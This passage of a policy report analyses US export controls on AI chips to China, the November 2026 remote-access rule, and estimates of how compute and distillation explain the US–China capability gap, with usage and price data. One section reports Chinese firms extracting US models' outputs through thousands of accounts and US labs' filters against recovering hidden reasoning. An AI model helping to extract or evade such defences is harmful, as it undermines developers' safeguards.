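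These cases show that the methods exist but not how common they are, because prosecutors learn only of the schemes that investigators detect. The filings also seldom connect a smuggled chip with a particular Chinese model. Amodei claimed that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $100 billion. If the Supermicro indictment is accurate, a single customer spent about $2.5 billion in two years, which is between those figures but much closer to the lower one.

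Shell companies also exploit a gap in the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted buyers. The restrictions covered only the companies named, so a banned company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended them to any company at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a trade truce with China.

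### Renting chips in South-East Asia

As the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the chips may have gone on to China, but Chinese labs could also use them without smuggling by renting computing time from data centres in those countries.

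The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending so much training data over the internet would have been slow and conspicuous. They trained a model on about 300 rented servers and took the results home. If each server held eight H100s, the company was using about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek had used for V3. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre whose intended customer was a Shanghai start-up.

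Most lawyers thought such rental arrangements were legal. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The user receives the results of a calculation, while the chip and the controlled technology stay where they are. The October 2023 rule prohibited sending a chip to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting.

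### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre has needed a licence if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any of the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firms that analysed the text agree that it applies to data centres in any foreign country, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it as a limit on data centres in embargoed countries.

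In H100s, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. It takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s to exceed it. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as high.

A lab that stays below the threshold can still do a good deal. Pre-training V3 took a reported 2,664,000 GPU-hours, which would take just under five months on 757 chips instead of two. The reinforcement learning and data generation for R1 would take about eight days. Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro at V3's speed per chip would take more than 14 months, too long for a competitive release. The limit would therefore hamper large new models much more than experiments, further training of existing models, or small commercial services.

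BIS anticipated several ways around the threshold. It adds up the computing power that covered companies use at one data centre or across "linked" ones, which work as a single system even if only a network connects them. A Chinese lab therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run across connected sites. It could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected providers, but these would be of little use for a single run.

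A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Customer checks must cover direct and indirect owners, partly because BIS expects some companies to restructure or spin off subsidiaries to avoid the rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also needed when someone else uses the data centre to train models or supply them to a covered company. Otherwise, a lab could have hired a foreign contractor to train its models.

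A company that sells servers to a foreign data centre must obtain the centre's records of its customers and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. A data centre can also break the rule after delivery, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer of the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale.

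Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which online shops and social media companies use, as long as the exporter reports them.

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This requirement is meant to stop smuggling and applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers report each month what they ship and to whom. They are still subject to the remote-access limit, so an American cloud company in Malaysia must watch how much it rents to Chinese customers. The United States could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule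 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power inside the United States, because it governs exports and a chip in an American data centre has not left the country, though American authorities can inspect those data centres more easily than foreign ones. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, without presuming that it will refuse them. How much computing power Moonshot and other Chinese labs lose will depend on those decisions as much as on the 12 million TPP threshold.

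Johnson noted that BIS released the rule days after a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after media reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) described her as a suspected Chinese spy, but AP said in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) that it could not independently confirm the reports. Johnson also cited reports that she helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence of such exports, and China has denied trying to ensnare Huang, according to Head Topics' *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO After Affair Raises Security Concerns*. The affair may have hastened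 the rule but probably did not prompt it, since the text is 132 pages long and export lawyers had long expected it.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS maintains that part of the ban is not new. It reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as already covering chips sent to a data centre where a Chinese company is the only remote user or takes more than half the computing power. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. National Law Review mocks the claim as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable".

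The history supports the critics. BIS had published advice that providing computing power was not an export. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale observes that by supporting the bill, BIS seemed to accept that it needed a change in the law. The government may also have been divided about the new rule, since BIS announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

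BIS has a stronger legal case for restricting future sales. Export law has long let it restrict an item because of how the buyer will use it, and a seller who knows that a chip will serve a Chinese lab is still exporting a chip. It is hardest to justify requiring a licence from a data centre that already has its chips and keeps serving a Chinese customer without buying more. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such an operator would break by continuing without a licence.

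A court may take a long time to settle the question. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts the agency's decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging federal rules. The Act also let BIS put the rule into force before taking public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. An operator that BIS penalised could still argue that the agency had exceeded its powers or given no fair warning.

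Many operators will probably comply without waiting for a judgment. BIS has warned that those who miss the 90-day deadline may "face future export restrictions", and an operator that cannot buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will struggle to keep its other customers.

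## Estimates of how far chip limits and distillation explain the gap

The November 2026 rule will reduce the computing power available to Chinese labs. How far this sets them back depends on why they are behind. Researchers cannot observe how China would have done without chip controls, so they have to estimate the controls' effect. They work out how long a lead the American advantage in compute should produce, then look for reasons why the measured lead is shorter.

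### From compute to months

The most cited estimate, summarised by ChinaTalk, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining gap of about 6.5 months is close to what benchmarks show.

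To get from compute to months, suppose that capability follows the logarithm of compute, so that every doubling is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

IFP's estimate that a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months implies that larger computers and better methods together advance the frontier about 13-fold a year, or 3.7 doublings. The *International AI Safety Report* gives annual growth of fivefold for compute and two- to sixfold for algorithms, which multiply to between 10- and 30-fold. At those rates, a 16-fold advantage is worth 10 to 14 months, so IFP's estimate is towards the top of the range but reasonable.

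The compute ratio is less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 percent, a ratio of only five. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (August 2026), by IFP's own researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues, used a ratio of about ten. The estimates differ partly because a national total includes chips that never train a frontier model, while the figure of 16 compares leading labs. By the formula, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 10.8 months and a fivefold advantage gives 7.5 months. Benchmarks show a gap of roughly 7.5 months, so a fivefold advantage would leave almost nothing for distillation to explain.

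IFP also has to assume that Chinese and American labs get equal value from each chip, apart from what the Chinese labs learn through distillation. Otherwise, the 6.5 months credited to distillation would include any advantage in Chinese engineering.

IFP based the size of that credit partly on DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's answers. In the formula, 6.5 months equals two doublings, so distillation would have to be worth a fourfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a similar estimate, a "several-fold" saving that is probably less than tenfold. However, it also relies on the R1 experiments and describes the evidence as patchy, so its agreement with IFP's estimate is weaker support than it appears.

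In IFP's August report, Fist and colleagues put the lead at about eight months and, citing "a US industry estimate", thought that countering distillation could add about seven more. That makes 15 months without distillation, compared with 13 in the later estimate, even though the later one was based on a larger compute advantage. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes an estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation, but it comes from Saif Khan, who co-wrote the August report, so it is hardly independent. Compute and distillation both seem to matter, but the estimated split between them could be wrong by several months.

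ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured gap because American labs keep their best models private for longer. It also suspects that Chinese labs gain more than 6.5 months from being second. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice environments for much less money, and knows which expensive ideas worked.

These estimates concern compute, and the export controls are only one reason why Chinese labs have so little of it. In his testimony Chan blamed a combination of the controls and limited capital. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by a group that forecasts AI development, gives figures that help to separate the two. It tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and it cites reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones did. By IFP's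 formula, the higher price is worth

3.25 × log₂ 1.6 ≈ 2.2 months

and the lower spending 6.5 months. This split probably gives the controls too little credit, because a company that cannot get the best chips has less reason to budget for them. But it does suggest that Chinese labs would still be behind if Washington lifted the controls tomorrow.

### If rented and smuggled chips disappeared

Some Chinese compute comes through channels that the US government is trying to close. IFP puts rented foreign chips at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times. If a share s of the supply disappeared, the American advantage would grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), so

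months lost = 3.25 × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

Losing both sources would multiply the American advantage by about 1.8 and cost Chinese labs a little under three months.

Other researchers give different shares. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of total compute but a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute at the time.

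| Chips that disappear | Share of supply | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, on IFP's figures | 20% | 1.0 |
| Rented, on IFP's figures | nearly 25% | 1.3 |
| Rented, as a share of frontier-usable compute | 33% | 1.9 |
| Smuggled, on Epoch's median | about 33% | 1.9 |
| Rented and smuggled, on IFP's figures | nearly 45% | 2.8 |

The estimated effect on the gap is one to three months, much less than the political argument over chip limits and distillation would suggest. The effect is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of chips. A lab that loses nearly half its chips loses less than one doubling, and the frontier takes about three months to advance that far.

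The loss could be larger for particular labs. Moonshot rents most of the compute it trains on, and a company that lost 80 percent of its supply would fall back by 7.5 months. Closing these channels would also prevent growth in supply. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of IFP's October report, says that rented compute was on course to rise from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China's total, including rented compute, would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same period.

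The effect of chip limits could also be smaller, because a lab can protect its most important project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A company short of chips can use most of them for its next flagship model and cut back on experiments and on serving customers. The shortage then appears first as slow service and delayed side projects, which don't lower benchmark scores.

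All the shares are uncertain because nobody has a register of Chinese chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and foreign rentals, and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents. It converted each chip to this unit by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by an H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that this method leaves out memory and software, so it can overstate the usefulness of a chip that has a high peak speed but is hard to use. The next day, a colleague's demand-side analysis for ChinaTalk estimated that China's AI industry needed 2.8 million. Its author acknowledged a good deal of guesswork, and the match between the two rough numbers could easily be luck. At the time, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of the total. By November, it had used a new model and lowered that share to a fifth.

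Estimates of smuggling vary even more, with Epoch's 90 percent range running from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, close to the bottom of the range, and the rest is an allowance for smuggling that investigators missed. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute, and losing them would set China back nearly four months.

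### What American labs have disclosed about distillation

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of distilling its models, and Anthropic did the same on 23 February, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Google has also reported such attempts. Anthropic gave the most detailed account. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had described DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts.

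MiniMax made about 13 million of the 16 million, and DeepSeek and Moonshot made the other three million or so. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of text this way. That is about 0.3% of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro, but post-training needs far less text than pre-training. Other developers have distilled R1's reasoning with about 4 billion tokens.

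In September Anthropic reported a much larger total, more than 180 million messages collected by five Chinese firms in five months. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, mostly aimed at software engineering and long tasks, and accused Xiaomi of harvesting its customers' coding sessions. Chinese firms may have copied far more than before, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Anthropic also decides which customers count as distillers, and it competes with the firms it accuses.

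DeepSeek denies that it deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's answers or that R1's success depended on them. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, and Beijing has dismissed American claims of aggressive and malicious distillation. Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. But a model could learn to do this without distillation, because many ordinary web pages contain chatbots' answers.

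Distillation is a normal technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI has sold tools for it. The dispute is over how much a rival can gain by using it without permission. American labs now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and similar methods, and a rival that trains on their models' answers avoids much of that computation.

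Distillation experiments show large gains on narrow skills. One small model rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples. Epoch AI found that the saving in pre-training compute depends heavily on the test. Qwen models that learned from R1 needed several times less compute to reach a given score on a set of hard science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics set. The gain looks smaller across a broad range of skills. The American open model Olmo 3 beat its rivals with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers did several other things besides distillation.

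A student model also has to be large enough to learn from its teacher. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics contest. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9 percent. Chip limits and distillation are therefore not separate causes whose effects can simply be added. Fist and colleagues argue that a lab that has only enough chips for a small model gains less from copying a big one, so tighter chip controls would also reduce the value of distillation.

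Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in use. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in an April memo quoted by ASIS International that they can "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". If he is right, the real gap is wider than benchmarks show, and some of the 6.5 months that IFP credits to distillation reflect better test scores but not better performance in use.

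Distillation cannot explain the innovations that Chan pointed to in Chinese papers. A closed model's answers do not reveal its design, so DeepSeek could not have got its compressed attention, or Moonshot its Kimi Delta Attention, by copying answers. But these designs save compute, while distillation supplies skill, so a lab can invent such designs and still depend on American models for some of its own models' skill. At the other extreme, Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, claims that only theft, copying and sabotage have kept Chinese developers from falling irrecoverably behind. Even IFP's figures do not support this, since they put Chinese labs about 13 months behind without distillation, roughly as far as they were in May 2024.

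Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened their defences by hiding their models' full reasoning and using automated filters to flag attempts at extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though they may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent.

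No outsider has checked these numbers, and a cut in data may not reduce capability by the same proportion. If MiniMax collected 100 billion tokens, a 90 percent reduction would leave it with 10 billion, still more than twice what others needed to distil R1. A 99 percent reduction would leave 1 billion, which might seriously hinder it. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. Coding will be especially hard to protect, because customers have to receive the programs they pay for.

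### Algorithms, talent and spillovers

Chinese labs may be keeping up by using their limited resources more cleverly. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch's Anson Ho, tests this idea against the rule that a method helps a lab with few chips close the gap only if it helps that lab more than it helps the leaders. If everyone gains equally, a tenfold disadvantage in compute stays tenfold.

Ho grants that scarcity can push a lab towards risky, efficient designs. A failed training run costs a frontier lab much more, so frontier labs may prefer methods they trust. But AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, and the labs with the most chips can run the most experiments. Some innovations also bring larger gains at larger scale. OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, produced the transformer (the network design behind almost all current language models), scaling laws and the first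 reasoning models.

Talent is also a weak explanation. More than half of the researchers who present papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, which helps explain why China is a serious competitor at all. It doesn't explain how Chinese labs with a fraction of the chips stay within months of the leaders, who also employ excellent researchers and pay them more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, Ho finds that the American salaries are still about twice as high.

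Spillovers are the most serious alternative explanation to distillation. Once one lab has shown that something is possible, others can rebuild it from published hints, conversations and new hires. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch's estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

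Ho still doubts that spillovers can make up for a tenfold gap. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy the results. Spillovers also run in both directions, so the leaders benefit from them too.

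Published methods now flow mainly from China to the United States, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do not. But US labs usually try expensive ideas first, and Chinese labs learn from them which ideas work. Reasoning models are the clearest case, with DeepSeek's R1 appearing only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Some of the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation probably comes from Chinese labs following ideas already shown to work, which chatbot filters cannot prevent.

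Ho attributes the steady gap in capability to a gap in compute that has not changed much either. In April he thought it might soon widen, as American companies opened data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, and he quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said that the gap in AI "is actually widening". Z.ai needs chips and investors, so Tang had little to gain by exaggerating American strength, unless he was appealing for government help.

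### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The main objection to the controls is that they cause only a short delay and, by sending Chinese buyers to Huawei, create a stronger competitor later.

Chinese buyers and developers have responded. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to the broker Everbright Securities. UBS thinks domestic firms could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. Jin and colleagues found a response in software too, by counting how often developers forked language-model projects, meaning they copied the code to modify it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among projects associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The increase was sharpest around the controls on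 computing hardware. This finding is a correlation, and it shows Chinese developers turning to open models they can run themselves, but it is little evidence of whether China can make the chips.

Estimates of chip output support the defenders of export controls. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites IFP's estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, between 1 and 2 percent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* found that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia each year until 2027, even if it made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate and kept expanding fast.

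Two bottlenecks hold Huawei back. SMIC, the state-backed factory that makes its processors, is expanding slowly and is still limited to 7-nanometre technology because it cannot buy the best tools. CXMT, China's hope for high-bandwidth memory, has begun to produce HBM3, which South Korean firms were shipping in 2022, but only about a fifth of its output is usable. DeepSeek, which reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, ran most of its inference on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

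All of this is consistent with Chinese chipmakers gaining share in their home market. If Nvidia loses most of its sales there, Huawei's share rises even if it makes no more chips than before. Total supply matters more to a lab than market share, and according to IFP, about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027 would still come from American-designed chips.

The objection also treats the controls as a single policy. Limits on finished chips give Chinese buyers a reason to choose Huawei, while limits on chipmaking tools prevent SMIC and CXMT from making enough chips to meet the demand. Fist and colleagues credit the tool controls with giving the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI compute. The US advantage in access to compute is far smaller because China makes up much of the difference with foreign chips. If China had to rely only on its own production, IFP's formula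 would put its labs 18 to 22 months behind.

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* concludes that selling Nvidia's H200 would do little to slow Huawei. Chinese demand exceeds what Huawei can make, so each imported chip would add to China's supply instead of replacing a Chinese chip. This argument is convincing while the shortage lasts, but it will be much less so if SMIC and CXMT solve their production problems, because Huawei would then have to compete for customers.

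Some signs point to faster progress in Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress had expected Huawei to have no chip matching the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since said that its Ascend 960DT, designed for training, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But the release date does not show how many chips Huawei can produce, and its announcements about its own products deserve some caution. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) also found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures of performance but still faced major bottlenecks.

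On present evidence, the controls have slowed China more than they have helped it, and they will probably continue to do so through 2027. After that, the objection that they help China gets stronger every year. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which supports the controls, accepts that they can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

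### What the November 2026 rule should change

*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* models how long the new limit on renting chips would hold back Chinese compute. It estimates that every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually blocks would delay the country's frontier compute by just over a month by the end of 2028.

This delay is longer than the one to two months in the table because ChinaTalk measures compute and the table measures capability. IFP expected China's compute to nearly double in little more than a year. At that pace, if China lost a third of its compute, it would need about seven months to make up the loss. Its models would fall behind by less because better methods and American examples would keep improving them. If the estimates are right, the rule alone should widen the capability gap from six or seven months to perhaps eight or nine.

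The rule's effect depends largely on how many rented chips it covers. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, which should make enforcement easier. But the company that runs the two largest sites earns 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, and BIS has exempted systems that only recommend content. A broad reading of that exemption would leave a good deal of compute outside the rule.

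Political will is also in doubt. ChinaTalk reports that, about a week after BIS issued the rule, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, from 2 December, Rhodium Group considers a middle path between firm enforcement and deal-making with Beijing more likely than either.

Chinese companies are already reporting trouble. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Because of the new restrictions, Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. These statements are fairly credible because executives don't like to tell investors that a product will be late, although a foreign government's restrictions also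 give them a convenient excuse for delays.

Some of the pressure began before the rule. After US officials raised concerns, Oracle dropped a deal in early November that would reportedly have rented Tencent 100,000 chips for five years. BIS also returned, without acting on them, applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in South-East Asia. Approval would have roughly doubled China's pool of rented compute. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung have started to pause shipments to some Chinese chip designers.

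The start-ups are in a worse position than the conglomerates. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for Chinese ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have to keep releasing models to raise the money they need to operate. Beijing could ease the shortage by allowing imports of Nvidia's H200s, since Hong Kong reportedly has a large stock of them.

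The effects of the rule and the labs' new defences will be hard to separate because they arrived within a few months of each other. Comparing companies may help. If chips are the main constraint, Moonshot should slip much further than ByteDance. If distilling American models matters more, Alibaba should also slip despite its stockpile of chips, since Anthropic accuses it of distilling on by far the largest scale.

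The time Chinese labs take to match Anthropic's Fable will be an early test of chip limits and American labs' defences. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match it in early 2027, and Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". Chinese labs have recently taken four to eight months to catch up with a record-setting American model, so a match before about February would be normal. It would also be weak evidence about the rule, because existing data centres have until 17 February to get a licence. A wait well into the spring would be the first real sign that the chip limits and defences were having an effect.

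## Usage, price and revenue data on the leading US labs' hold

Cheap Chinese models have gained a large share of AI use since early 2025, but a far smaller share of revenue. Whether the leading US labs have lost their hold on the market depends on the measure, and commentators often confuse four of them: downloads, traffic through routing services, business use and revenue.

### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Chinese models were also the starting point for 70 percent of new derivatives, which are models made by retraining published ones, in February 2026, up from 10 percent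 in November 2023.

Most of this lead comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million downloads. Without Qwen, the Chinese total falls to about 208 million, less than a third of the American one. Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about three-quarters of all downloads, and few customers would use one in place of the best Claude or GPT model. The best American models are closed, so they do not appear in the data.

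Download counts are an imprecise measure of use. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so automated software tests that fetch the same small model every day inflate the total. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people adds only one download. Lambert and Brand think the trends are still right, because other usage data show the same pattern.

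At first, Chinese developers mainly displaced Meta's free Llama models. In January 2025, Llama handled 37.4 percent of the tokens processed by the ten most popular open models on OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to AI models. By August, Chinese models had replaced Llama in the top ten.

### Traffic through routing services

OpenRouter lets developers send each request to any of hundreds of models from competing companies, and it publishes how many tokens each model processes. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion. Chinese models account for about two-thirds of all traffic in the newest figures, reported in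 DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed 100 trillion tokens in a week. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, December 2025), a study of the whole platform, was based on roughly the same number of tokens.

Rankings of the top models exaggerate the Chinese lead. For the week of 5 to 11 October, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones. But the platform processed 172 trillion tokens that week, so these figures omit more than a third of the traffic, presumably from models further down the list. For the same week, The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) gave Chinese companies 48 percent of requests, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together 40.3 percent. Part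 of the difference may come from counting requests instead of tokens. The rest is probably because American companies' customers spread their use over more models, few of which reach the top nine.

Even complete OpenRouter data would be a poor guide to the whole market. Yicai Global points out that the data exclude requests sent directly to a developer or through a cloud company, models that companies run on their own machines, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenRouter also attracts developers who want to compare prices and switch easily, and these customers are the most likely to choose a cheap Chinese model.

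### Business use

Companies that use routing services have moved quickly to Chinese models. Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026) reports data that the broadcaster CNBC obtained from OpenRouter and Vercel, a web-hosting company with a similar service. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed 6 to 13 percent of businesses' tokens in February 2026 and 57 to 67 percent in mid-September. The figures cover companies in the United States, Europe and 82 countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Committees of the US House of Representatives have begun to investigate the risks.

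Harpreet Arora, Vercel's head of agent infrastructure, said that once a model is good enough for a job, the price difference becomes irresistible. Answering a guest's question about a refund seldom requires the best model, and Chan told Congress that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive.

The CNBC figures, however, measure tokens and leave out contracts that large companies sign directly with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they do not show who has most of the corporate market. A bank that pays for thousands of Claude accounts, for example, would not appear in them. The figures do show that Chinese models are now good enough for a great deal of paid work.

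### The cost of the same job

Chinese models are usually cheaper, though the difference depends on which models one compares. The Dong-A Ilbo reported in October that DeepSeek charged as little as $0.15 per million input tokens, against $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, also costs $2 per million input tokens, and $6 per million output tokens, according to The Indian Express. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, more than OpenAI charges for Sol.

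Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Opus 5 make a fair pair, because both were new flagships in the summer of 2026. Alibaba's prices were 40 percent of Anthropic's for input and 24 percent for output, according to Zhu (2026), in *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*. Opus 5 therefore cost $5 and $25. Suppose a programming job requires the model to read 400,000 tokens and write 20,000:

Opus 5: 0.4 × $5 + 0.02 × $25 = $2.50

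Qwen3.8-Max: 0.4 × $2 + 0.02 × $6 = $0.92

If Qwen needs twice as many tokens because it takes more steps, its cost rises to $1.84, and at 2.7 times as many tokens it loses its price advantage. Failures also raise the cost of each finished job. If Opus completes 80 percent of such jobs and Qwen, using twice the tokens, completes 50 percent, a finished job costs $3.13 with Opus and $3.68 with Qwen. These token counts and success rates are invented, but they show why list prices can be a poor guide to the cost of a finished job.

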